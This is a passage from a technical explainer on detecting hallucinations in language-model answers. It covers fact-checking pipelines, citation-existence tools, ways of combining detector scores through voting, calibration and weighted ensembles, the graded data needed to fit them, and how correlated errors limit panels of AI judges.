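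Long documents are harder to check. The same model's balanced accuracy was 80% on documents under 200 words and 75% on those of 800 words or more, although the mix of datasets also changed with length. On the summaries of news articles, it caught only 21 of 57 unsupported cases.

### How far people agree

Some of those misses may be labelling errors. Seo and colleagues ran four language models on 1,749 benchmark examples and picked out 344 in which a model disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that held up under automated review. Two annotators examined each of the 344, spending about four minutes per example, and at first agreed on only 52.4%. After a second round, the researchers classed 117 examples (6.7% of the full set) as mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) as ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football team.

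Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of checkers. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine, behind larger models that it had seemed to beat. In the sample from the news-summary dataset that Hobbs and Hinson also used, the number of unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21. However, Seo and colleagues looked for mistakes only where a model disagreed with the label, so the cleaned labels may favour language models. The 52.4% also comes only from disputed cases, so it does not estimate how often people agree on ordinary claims.

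Annotators agree much more often on simple facts. For a tenth of the data in *FActScore*, two annotators checked the same biographies against Wikipedia. They agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which model had written the biographies.

### Searching for the evidence

If the travel assistant has no copy of the museum's website, the checker has to find it. *FActScore* automated an early version of this process. For each claim in a biography, it retrieves passages from Wikipedia, adds them to a prompt and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

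score = supported claims ÷ all claims.

Human annotators found support for 42.5% of the claims written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. ChatGPT accepted 82% of all the claims when it judged from memory, but 48% when it had the passages.

An average score can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. The best automatic version came within two percentage points of the human scores, but random verdicts would have missed InstructGPT's score by only 7.5 points. Such errors matter little for comparing models, but a service deciding whether to show a particular answer needs the individual verdicts, which Min and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect.

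Checkers then moved from Wikipedia to the web. SAFE, from 2024, sends several Google queries for each claim and judges it from the short extracts in the search results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which SAFE wrongly accepted, after reading repetitive and misleading extracts, that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. A checker that sent one query and processed the top five results more carefully judged the claim correctly.

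Newer checkers read whole documents and search again if something is missing. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compares them with older ones on 621 claims from AI-written research reports. The paper's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, summarises the documents it finds and then queries each one in detail. The recall and false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published figures, with both contradicted and inconclusive claims counted as hallucinated.

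| Checker | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 53% | 77% | 63% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55% | 61% | 49% |
| SAFE | 56% | 80% | 59% |
| FIRE | 59% | 59% | 42% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69% | 22% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83% | 76% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87% | 80% | 8% |

All but the last of these checkers used GPT-4.1. SAFE caught as many hallucinated claims as the best checker but wrongly flagged more than half of the sound ones. The evidence for a research claim is often spread across a paper, and checkers that rely on short extracts tend to reject a claim when they can't find it stated in one place. GPT-Researcher, a general research tool, wrongly accepted claims when it found text on the same topic.

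These results probably favour DeepFact-Eval, because earlier versions of it helped to revise the benchmark's labels. On SciFact, an outside benchmark of scientific claims, it matched the existing labels 84.6% of the time. DeepFact-Eval is expensive, at $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or about $35 for an answer with 30 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76%.

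Experts found the task hard too. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, with test claims whose answers were known hidden among the other claims. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Most of these claims contained planted errors, so the figure mainly reflects how often the specialists caught an error. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three successive checkers.

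### Fixed rules for citations, numbers and quotations

A program can check whether a reference exists by looking it up, which requires no judgement about meaning. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a tool that compares a reference with records in three databases of academic work, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and scores how closely the text matches. The tool should find no matching record for the citation to Hartmann and Liu, even if every language model rates the citation as plausible.

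Existing tools also flag many real references. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which were invented or had other serious problems.

| Tool | Problem references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 |
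| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 |

Many false alarms came from misreading references in PDF files or from gaps in the databases. HalRef, which is designed for the format of one family of conferences, did no better than chance. A chatbot service can avoid misreading references by having the model return the title, authors and year in separate fields, so it might have fewer false alarms.

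A flag from these tools is also less likely to be right when few references are hallucinated. Badalova and Mayr cite estimates that 0.2% to 1.9% of references in four large collections of papers from 2025 were hallucinated. Even at the top of that range, only about one flag in 25 would be right. According to *CiteAnchor* (2026), the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS used automated reference checks in 2026 but passed the flagged references to human reviewers. The rate of hallucinated references can be much higher in chatbot output. Aljamaan (2024) found invented titles in 34% of 500 references from medical chatbots.

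A reference that fails the first lookup may just have a misspelt title, so a second lookup can clear some of the false alarms. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) describes a search through millions of references in which the first lookup matched 95.1%. A language model then cleaned up the remaining entries before a search on Google Scholar.

A reference can be real but irrelevant to the question. In Aljamaan's study, 62% of the 500 references were irrelevant, far more than had invented titles. At least 139 therefore had a real title but were irrelevant, and an existence check would pass them.

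Another rule checks whether each number in the answer appears in the source. On the museum answer, a crude version would wrongly pass "under-18s" because "18" appears in the closing time "18:00", and wrongly flag "8 p.m." because the website has "20:00". In the test by Hobbs and Hinson, a number rule correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. Such a rule has to convert times, units and rounded figures before comparing them, and should check what each number refers to.

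A quotation rule searches the source for the quoted words. It can detect an invented quotation with little computation if the source is complete and the rule ignores differences in punctuation and spacing. It doesn't check whether the quotation supports the claim. One search procedure in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) accepted an intermediate answer only if the program found the supporting quotation in the source. That procedure was 14 to 23 percentage points less accurate than a single search, but many of its other steps could also fail, so the result is weak evidence about quotation checks themselves.

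Even a simple rule can misfire. Another rule in the same study triggered an extra review when a claim reported someone's words. It wrongly flagged "35% of revenue goes to states" because "states" can also be a verb.

### How errors multiply

Suppose retrieval finds the needed evidence for 85% of claims, and the verdict is right for 90% of those. Both steps then succeed for 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, or about 77%, of claims. If errors on different claims were independent, the checker would get all four claims in the museum answer right only about 34% of the time.

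The effect on users depends on what the service does with claims it can't settle. We assume that each claim can be settled by some source, that the service marks a claim "not settled" when evidence is missing, and that a wrong verdict labels a supported claim as contradicted or a contradicted claim as supported.

| Claims the service flags | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted only | 76.5% | 8.5% |
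| Contradicted or not settled | 91.5% | 23.5% |

A strict rule flags claims even when retrieval finds no evidence that settles them. This catches more false claims but also wrongly flags more true ones. If 5% of claims are false, about 17% of the claims it flags are actually false, compared with about 32% under a lenient rule that lets unsettled claims pass.

Pavlíček and colleagues measured retrieval and judgement separately, using a model with nine billion parameters. They checked 293 claims, first against small collections of passages that human annotators had selected as evidence. Nearly all the evidence reached the judge, but the checker was still wrong on 62 of the 228 claims that had evidence, and in 56 of those cases the judge had the complete evidence. For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge's reasoning correctly concluded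 that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". A validation rule detected the mismatch but could only change the verdict to "not enough information".

The researchers then had the checker search all of Wikipedia for the claims based on it. The judge received complete evidence for 109 of the 128 claims that had any (85%). In the small collections, the judge had been right about 80% of the time when it had complete evidence, so multiplying the two rates predicts that the checker would get about 68% of claims right. It got 101 right (79%), the same number as before. It may have found other passages that were good enough, or the model may have learned some of the answers in training. The product of the two rates is therefore a useful warning, but it can be too low.

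Letting the model ask follow-up questions or choose its own searches took about two to nine times as many calls as a single search, without reliably improving the results. However, the study was small, and an identical request sometimes produced a different verdict on a second run, so small gains could have gone unnoticed.

Judges can also be too strict with good evidence. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, analyzes 150 errors on claims taken from papers. In 83 of them, the checker had found the right passage but did not accept the claim because a small detail, such as an exact count, was missing. In another 54, it had not retrieved the right passage.

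### Wrong, outdated and missing sources

A model may not read evidence that is available to it. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the relevant Wikipedia page itself, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. It endorsed none when the same page was in the prompt. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, endorsed 11 of 47 claims when it had to find the page and one of 50 when the page was in the prompt. A service that knows which page holds a fact should therefore include that page in the prompt.

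Checking a claim against a web page doesn't help if the page is out of date, like a help page that still gives a shop's old return period. A web search can compare several sources, but they may repeat the same mistake. Badalova and Mayr cite an audit in The Lancet that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a reference without a clear record could still count as real if Google Scholar showed consistent citations of a work with the same title. An invented reference could pass that test once enough papers had copied it.

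Other claims have no source that settles them. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, an AI search service, and found seven for which the only evidence against them was that Wikipedia did not mention them. One was that an actor had donated to charity, which could easily be true. Similarly, no website is likely to prove or disprove the claim about local families and the museum.

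A checker may treat a related page as proof. The study by Pavlíček and colleagues included 65 Wikipedia claims labelled as having too little evidence for a verdict. When the checker searched small document collections, which often held nothing on the subject, it correctly left 49 of these claims unsettled. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it left only 14 unsettled and marked nearly all the others as supported or refuted. Some of those verdicts may be right, because the annotators could have missed a relevant sentence among more than five million pages.

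## Combining several scores into one decision

If detectors miss different hallucinations, a service that runs several should miss fewer than a service that runs only one. But it then has several scores for each answer and needs a rule to combine them into one decision.

### Voting

The simplest rule is to count how many detectors flag an answer. Suppose a service runs three detectors, each with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and that their errors are independent. If one detector misses a hallucination, the others are no more likely than usual to miss it, and the same holds for false alarms.

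If the service flags an answer when any of the three detectors does, it misses a hallucination only when all three miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. But one false alarm is enough to flag a sound answer, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. If the service requires at least two flags, recall is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78.4%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.7%. The table applies each rule to 10,000 answers, of which 500 are hallucinated.

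| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 70% | 5% | 350 | 475 | 42% |
| Any of the three | 97.3% | 14.3% | 487 | 1,355 | 26% |
| At least two | 78.4% | 0.7% | 392 | 69 | 85% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.01% | 172 | 1 | 99% |

Requiring two flags gives higher recall and fewer false alarms than using a single detector. Adjusting a single detector's threshold could not match these results. If its scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, loosening the threshold to a 14.3% false-alarm rate would raise recall to only 86%, and tightening it to a 0.7% rate would cut recall to 39%.

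Real detectors share errors, so combining them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested two uncertainty scores on a model that reads images as well as text. Separately, the scores had recalls of 88.5% and 90.6%. Flagging an answer when either score flagged it raised recall to 92.4%, whereas independent errors would have given 98.9%. F1 rose from 0.914 for the better score to 0.923 for the combination. The published figures imply that about 82% of the test answers were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 0.90.

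Voting also ignores how far each score is from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, scores of 0.61 and 0.99 each count as one flag. For the three independent detectors, voting catches 78.4% of hallucinations at a 0.7% false-alarm rate. Averaging their scores would catch about 90% at the same rate, again assuming the scores follow bell curves. Most systems therefore combine the scores first and apply one threshold to the result.

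### Putting the scores on one scale

Raw scores from different detectors are rarely comparable. Perplexity starts at 1 and has no upper limit, while the semantic entropy of ten samples runs from 0 to 2.30. A self-judgment is usually a probability that the answer is right, so a high score means low risk, the reverse of the other two. In a plain sum of the three, a change in perplexity from 2 to 6 would outweigh any change in the self-judgment, which can move by at most 1. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) reports that combining raw scores was ineffective for this reason, but that even a simple average worked well after normalisation or calibration.

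Scores with known limits are easy to convert to a common scale. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes how UQLM, an open-source toolkit from the US health company CVS Health, turns each score into a confidence between 0 and 1. For semantic entropy, UQLM divides the score by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from 1. The ten answers about the napping study had an entropy of 0.90 out of a possible 2.30, so their confidence is 1 − 0.90 ÷ 2.30 = 0.61, or a risk of 0.39. A judge's verdict becomes 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect".

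For a score without fixed limits, a service can use the lowest and highest values in a sample of its past answers:

scaled score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest).

This min-max scaling needs no graded answers. It was part of an early success in machine translation, where a hallucination is a translation detached from the original text. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) combined the scaled scores of six or seven detectors in a weighted sum. On 3,415 translations from German to English, the AUROC rose from 0.917 for the best single detector to 0.941. At 90% recall, the false-alarm rate fell from 27% to 17%. On a second dataset covering ten language directions, the AUROC rose from 0.888 to 0.912.

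Taking the highest scaled score instead of the sum gave an AUROC of 0.807 on the second dataset, well below the best single detector. A maximum works like the rule that flags an answer when any detector does, so one unreliable detector can give many sound answers high combined scores. With min-max scaling, a single extreme value in the sample squeezes all the ordinary scores into a narrow range.

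Two scores can also share a range and still mean different things. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, one method gave most answers a risk between 0.05 and 0.20, although 39% to 69% of those answers were hallucinated. Another, which used an entailment model, gave 74% of answers a score above 0.9 whether or not they were hallucinated. Averaging the two scores would wrongly treat a 0.2 from the first method as low risk.

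Calibration corrects this by using answers already checked for hallucinations. If half the answers that a detector scored around 0.15 turn out to be hallucinated, the service replaces 0.15 with 0.5. Once every detector is calibrated this way, a score of 0.5 means the same thing whichever detector produced it. Calibration does not make a weak detector informative. A detector that scored every answer at the service's overall hallucination rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish hallucinated answers from the rest. The best-calibrated method in *HalluScan* had an AUROC of 0.527, barely above chance.

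The right correction may also differ between topics. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) grouped questions and answers by similarity, allowing groups to overlap, and repeatedly adjusted the scores in the group with the largest error until every group's scores were close to its observed rate. On summaries from HaluEval, this lowered the Brier score of a true-or-false check from 0.385, which is worse than always answering 50%, to 0.198. On FEVER, a set of claims with source documents, the Brier score of the best check worsened slightly, from 0.058 to 0.063.

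### Weighted averages

With the scores on one scale, the service can average them and give better detectors more weight:

s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K = Σ w_k s_k.

Here s_k is the risk score from detector k, and the weights w_k are zero or positive and add up to 1. The napping citation has three risk scores: 0.15 from the model's stated confidence, 0.51 from its length-normalised token probability and 0.85 from SelfCheckGPT. With equal weights, the combined risk is 0.50. If the service gives SelfCheckGPT a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the risk is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.64. With a threshold of 0.6, the service flags the citation only if it uses the second set of weights.

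BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, introduced, uses fixed weights and needs no graded answers. It joins consistency sampling to self-judgment. For the sampling part, it asks the question five more times at a high temperature and tells the model to reason step by step. An entailment model estimates how likely each new answer is to contradict the original. The similarity between the two is

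0.8 × (1 − probability of contradiction) + 0.2 × (1 if the answers match exactly, otherwise 0).

The consistency score, O, is the average over the five samples. The model is then prompted to rate its answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and prompted again to check whether it is really sure. Each reply counts as 1 for correct, 0 for incorrect or 0.5 for uncertain, and the average of the two is the self-judgment score, S. The overall confidence is 0.7 × O + 0.3 × S. If O is 0.3 for the napping citation and the model replies "correct" (1) and then "not sure" (0.5), S is 0.75 and the confidence is 0.435.

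Chen and Mueller argue that the two parts complement each other, since a model may repeat the same nonsense but reject it when asked whether it is correct. The table shows their AUROC results for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column shows BSDetector's results when its samples are generated without the step-by-step instruction.

| Questions | Sampling alone | Self-judgment alone | BSDetector | BSDetector without reasoning |
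|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 | 0.837 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 | 0.882 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 | 0.665 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 | 0.792 |

On GSM8K, BSDetector was hardly better than self-judgment alone when its samples didn't include reasoning. Most of its advantage there depended on the reasoning, because an answer the model worked out step by step is a better check on one it gave directly. On trivia, removing the reasoning reduced performance by only 0.025, so combining the signals probably explains more of the gain. The method adds seven calls per answer, and doubling the samples to ten brought little improvement except on CSQA. Current models usually reason without being told to, so the reasoning instruction would probably add less today than it did with the much older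 GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Fitting the weights

Chen and Mueller chose their weights, 0.7 and 0.3, by hand. UQLM instead fits its weights to a set of graded answers. It runs every detector on these answers and searches for the weights that give the highest AUROC. It then keeps those weights and searches for the threshold with the best F1. Alternatively, it can search for the weights and the threshold together. A company that can tolerate false alarms on 2% of sound answers can look for the highest recall within that limit instead of the best F1.

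A later version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* compares UQLM's ensemble with its best single detector on six sets of questions and four answering models. The ensemble scored higher in 18 of the 24 comparisons by AUROC and in 16 by F1. In the rest, the best single detector did as well or better.

Results from an earlier version show that the gains can be mixed. Bouchard and Chauhan used 1,000 questions from each set and 15 extra samples per question. The table gives F1 for answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 2023 model. Here, F1 measures how well a method recognises correct answers, not hallucinations.

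| Questions | Best single detector | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (science) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The ensemble won once, tied twice and lost three times. On the answers used to fit the weights, a weighted average can never do worse than its best component, because the search could always give that component all the weight. The losses appear only on new answers, which the weights fit less well.

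The comparison also puts the ensemble at a disadvantage, because the best single detector was identified from the test results and was not the same for every question set. A company choosing a detector in advance might pick the wrong one. The ensemble rarely came first, but it was among the top two methods on all six sets, so it is a safer choice than it appears from the table.

### What a learned classifier adds

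A company can also train a small classifier with the detectors' scores as its inputs. Logistic regression is the closest to a weighted average:

risk = σ(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K + b).

This is the same formula as for a probe, with detector scores instead of activations. The weights no longer have to add up to 1, and the output is a probability that is usually better calibrated than an average.

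A random forest can also learn conditions. It averages many decision trees, each of which sorts answers through a series of yes-or-no tests on the scores. For example, a tree can learn to treat a low token probability as a warning only when the samples also disagree. It would then not flag an answer whose wording was hard to predict but whose meaning stayed the same across samples. A weighted average can't apply this rule because a low token probability always adds the same amount of risk.

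The same flexibility makes trees prone to overfitting, which means learning patterns that occur only by chance in the graded answers. With 20 scores and 100 graded answers, a tree can easily find a combination of conditions that happens to separate the hallucinated answers from the rest.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compared these methods on answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The detectors used sampling, token probabilities and self-judgment, but no documents. The tasks were short questions, programming, and long answers about rivers and mushrooms. The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single detector in 30 of 32 settings, and its probabilities were the best calibrated in 29.

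Combining the scores raised the average AUROC moderately, from about 0.79 to 0.82, over the 20 settings with short answers. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would raise recall from roughly 44% to 50% at a 10% false-alarm rate. The largest gain was 0.07, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics, while gains on programming were 0.01 to 0.02. Chauhan and colleagues picked the best of four ways of combining the scores in each setting, which slightly favours the ensembles. But they also picked the best single detector by its test results, from a longer list.

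No single method of combining scores was best on every task. On one set of mathematics questions, random forests reached 0.90 with both Gemini models, while the weighted average stayed between about 0.80 and 0.86. Logistic regression was competitive on all the tasks and often stopped improving after 100 to 200 graded responses, whereas random forests needed 300 to 500 to level off. Boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors, sometimes got worse as the training set grew.

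In 2025, Bouchard and Chauhan found that logistic regression did worse than most of the detectors it combined. The newer study penalised large weights and used cross-validation to choose the strength of the penalty, which may explain its better result. A standard classifier may not work well without such precautions.

The variety of the inputs mattered more than their number. An ensemble of six token-probability scores from a single answer beat its best component in only 11 of 20 settings, while ensembles that used only the model's text did so in 19 of 20. Chauhan and colleagues call the text-only ensembles nearly as effective as the full ones, but their average AUROC was about 0.03 lower, which is as much as the full ensembles gained over the best single detector. A company can still benefit from combining detectors without access to token probabilities, but it gives up much of the accuracy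 that the full ensembles offer.

### Choosing which scores to pay for

Every added detector takes more computation, and some add little. Valentin and colleagues let the company limit the number of model calls, then tried every combination of detectors within that limit. About ten detectors give roughly a thousand combinations, and fitting a separate logistic regression to each took 1.8 seconds in total. Before fitting, they calibrated each score and converted it to a logit, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so a move from 0.90 to 0.99 counts for more than one from 0.50 to 0.59.

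On HaluEval summaries, two calls were enough to match the full set of detectors, and on FEVER three were enough. On trivia, the full set reached an accuracy of 85.9%, compared with 80.1% for SelfCheckGPT with ten samples. Five calls, half as many as SelfCheckGPT used, only matched its accuracy. In another trivia test, with answers from the open model Mixtral, SelfCheckGPT and a true-or-false check using three calls in total did as well as SelfCheckGPT alone with nine. Adding a different kind of detector that needs few calls can therefore replace several samples.

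Whether combining scores helps also depends on the measure. On BIG-Bench, a mixed collection of tasks, combining them raised accuracy from 64.2% to 65.9% but lowered F1 from 0.65 to 0.60. A company that cared mainly about F1 would have done better to keep the single true-or-false check.

### Combining unlike signals

The detectors in these studies mostly depend on the answering model's own knowledge or uncertainty. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) combined two detectors that use very different methods to compare an answer with supplied documents. One was LettuceDetect, the classifier that marks unsupported tokens. Its highest token score became its score for the whole answer.

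The other was a probe on a separate open model, called the observer, which reads the documents, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. The probe averages the observer's middle-layer activations over the answer's tokens and predicts whether any part of the answer lacks support. Like the second-model probes of Obeso and colleagues, it needs only text from the answering model.

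The combined score was 0.45 times LettuceDetect's score plus 0.55 times the probe's. The table gives results on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, with Qwen2.5-14B as the observer. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency of hallucinations.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.101 |
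| Probe | 0.894 | 0.763 | 0.073 |
| Both | 0.924 | 0.820 | 0.037 |

If the scores are bell-shaped, these AUROCs correspond to recalls of about 61%, 69% and 77% at a 10% false-alarm rate. The probe did best on summaries, where LettuceDetect did worst (0.838 against 0.746). LettuceDetect did slightly better than the probe on writing from structured data, where a wrong value is easy to catch by checking the record. Averaging the two detectors' probabilities improved calibration because their errors tended to go in opposite directions and partly cancelled.

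Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weights on the same 2,700 answers they used for the results, which could have inflated those results. They checked this by using equal weights, which need no tuning. AUROC hardly changed (0.9236 instead of 0.9240), but F1 fell from 0.820 to 0.804. Changing the weights shifts the combined scores, so a threshold of 0.5 no longer selects the same answers. The improvement in ranking therefore looks solid, but the improvement at a fixed threshold comes partly from tuning.

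Pooling the six models' answers also raises the AUROC, because the models hallucinated at rates from 9% to 56% and a detector can score higher just by distinguishing weak models from strong ones. The average AUROC within each model's answers was 0.896 for the combination, 0.857 for the probe and 0.826 for LettuceDetect. The combination's gain over the probe is therefore 0.04, slightly larger than with pooled answers. However, all six models date from 2023, and it is unclear whether the two detectors complement each other as well on the subtler errors of current models.

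Mi and colleagues combined a probe with self-judgment during training instead of averaging the two scores. The model answers a question, then outputs "yes" or "no" when asked whether its answer is right. One probe uses the activations behind the answer to predict whether the answer is right, and a second uses the activations behind the yes-or-no verdict to predict whether that verdict is right.

The two probes' predictions should be consistent, because a "yes" verdict from the model is right exactly when its answer is right, and a "no" verdict is right exactly when its answer is wrong. For example, if the model approves the napping citation but the second probe gives an 80% chance that this verdict is wrong, the citation should have an 80% chance of being hallucinated. If the first probe gives 40% instead, training pushes the two predictions closer together. After training, only the first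 probe has to run, so the service doesn't have to generate a self-judgment for each answer.

The method raised SAPLMA's average macro F1 by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points on the four models tested. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were larger on datasets left out of training, at 2.6 to 4.3 points. This may be because a shortcut that works on one dataset is less likely to work on both probes. Running both probes on each answer and averaging their scores added only about half a point more for SAPLMA and took nearly twice the computation. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that combining the two signals can't in theory help when both misclassify an answer.

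### The graded answers a fit needs

Calibration, weights and thresholds all depend on graded answers, which should come from the service's own traffic. For logistic regression, 100 to 200 responses were often enough, but they came from benchmarks on which models make many mistakes. If hallucinations appear in 1% of a service's answers, 200 random answers would contain about two, far too few to show which detectors catch them. Even at 5%, a company would have to grade about 1,000 answers to find 50.

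The company can find more hallucinations by grading mainly the answers that its detectors flag. But the graded set would contain few of the hallucinations that every detector misses, so the ensemble would look better than it is. The company therefore also has to grade a random sample of unflagged answers, and give each of them more weight to make up for how few it graded.

The share of hallucinations in the graded set also affects the probabilities. Suppose half the graded answers are hallucinated, compared with 5% in the service, and the set is otherwise representative. The actual odds that an answer in the service is hallucinated are then one-nineteenth of the predicted odds. A predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of 5%, and a predicted 90% to about 32%. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but a company that took the 90% literally would greatly overestimate how many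 of its flags are right.

Grading is easiest when a reference answer exists. In Chauhan and colleagues' study, two people graded 400 short answers against reference answers and agreed on 97.5% of them, and a language model agreed with them about as often. Ordinary conversations have no reference answers, and the annotators of AuthenHallu agreed much less often. The company should also keep some graded answers out of the fitting, because the weights and the threshold will look good on the answers used to set them.

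An ensemble fitted to one model can become outdated when the company changes models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the best token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.84 with GPT-4o but 0.54 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An ensemble fitted to GPT-4o would rely heavily on a score that is almost useless for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chauhan and colleagues found that ensembles usually transferred well between related datasets, losing at most 0.03 of AUROC, but they did not test transfer between models or between unrelated tasks.

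Detectors that read only text are less sensitive to a change of language model. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one model's answers out of the probe's training, the AUROC on that model changed by about 0.02 at most. The threshold may still need changing, because one that suits a hallucination rate of 35% is unlikely to be the best one at 10%. With a threshold of 0.5, the combined detector's F1 was only 0.56 to 0.58 on the two models that hallucinated in about 10% of their answers, though some of that drop comes from the lower hallucination rate itself.

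Whenever a company changes its model, it should therefore grade a new set of answers and refit the weights and threshold. It would need most of these graded answers anyway to find the best single detector. If the ensemble does no better than that detector on answers not used for fitting, the company can run that detector alone and save the cost of the others.

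## Errors that detectors share

The three detectors in the voting example each had a recall of 70%, and because their errors were independent, only 2.7% of hallucinations escaped all three. Suppose instead that 20% of hallucinations are invisible to every one of them, perhaps because the models they rely on all learned the same falsehood. Each detector catches 87.5% of the rest, so its recall is still 0.80 × 0.875 = 70%, and testing it alone would reveal no difference. A service that flags an answer when any detector does now misses the invisible 20% plus the few others that escape all three:

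0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³ = 20.2%.

Of 500 hallucinations a week, 101 get through instead of about 13. Other voting rules lose less.

| Rule | Recall with independent errors | Recall with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| At least two | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| All three | 34.3% | 53.6% |

When detectors miss the same hallucinations, flagging on any single vote suffers most, because it works well only if one detector often catches what the others miss. The two-vote rule hardly changes, but its main advantage was a low false-alarm rate, and detectors can share false alarms too. If all three detectors wrongly flag the same 2% of sound answers and each still has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the two-vote rule raises about 216 false alarms a week instead of 69, and its precision falls from 85% to 64%.

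### How many independent votes a panel is worth

To measure how far judges share errors, researchers record a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one, then compute the correlation between every pair of judges. The average, r, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all the judges fail on exactly the same items. A formula from survey sampling converts it into an effective number of votes:

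n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) r),

where k is the number of judges. It comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of k independent errors has variance v/k. With correlation r, the variance is

v × [r + (1 − r)/k],

and n_eff is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance. Adding judges shrinks the term (1 − r)/k, which represents mistakes particular to one judge. The r stays, because averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone makes. However many judges a company adds, n_eff can therefore never exceed 1/r.

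| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Limit (1/r) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

In the blind-spot example, the correlation between two detectors' misses is 0.58. The three detectors are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and adding more similar detectors would never raise that number above 1.7.

### Nine judges, about two votes

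Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one short text implies another, contradicts it or does neither (textual entailment). A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. On 1,000 items from the dataset MNLI, r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

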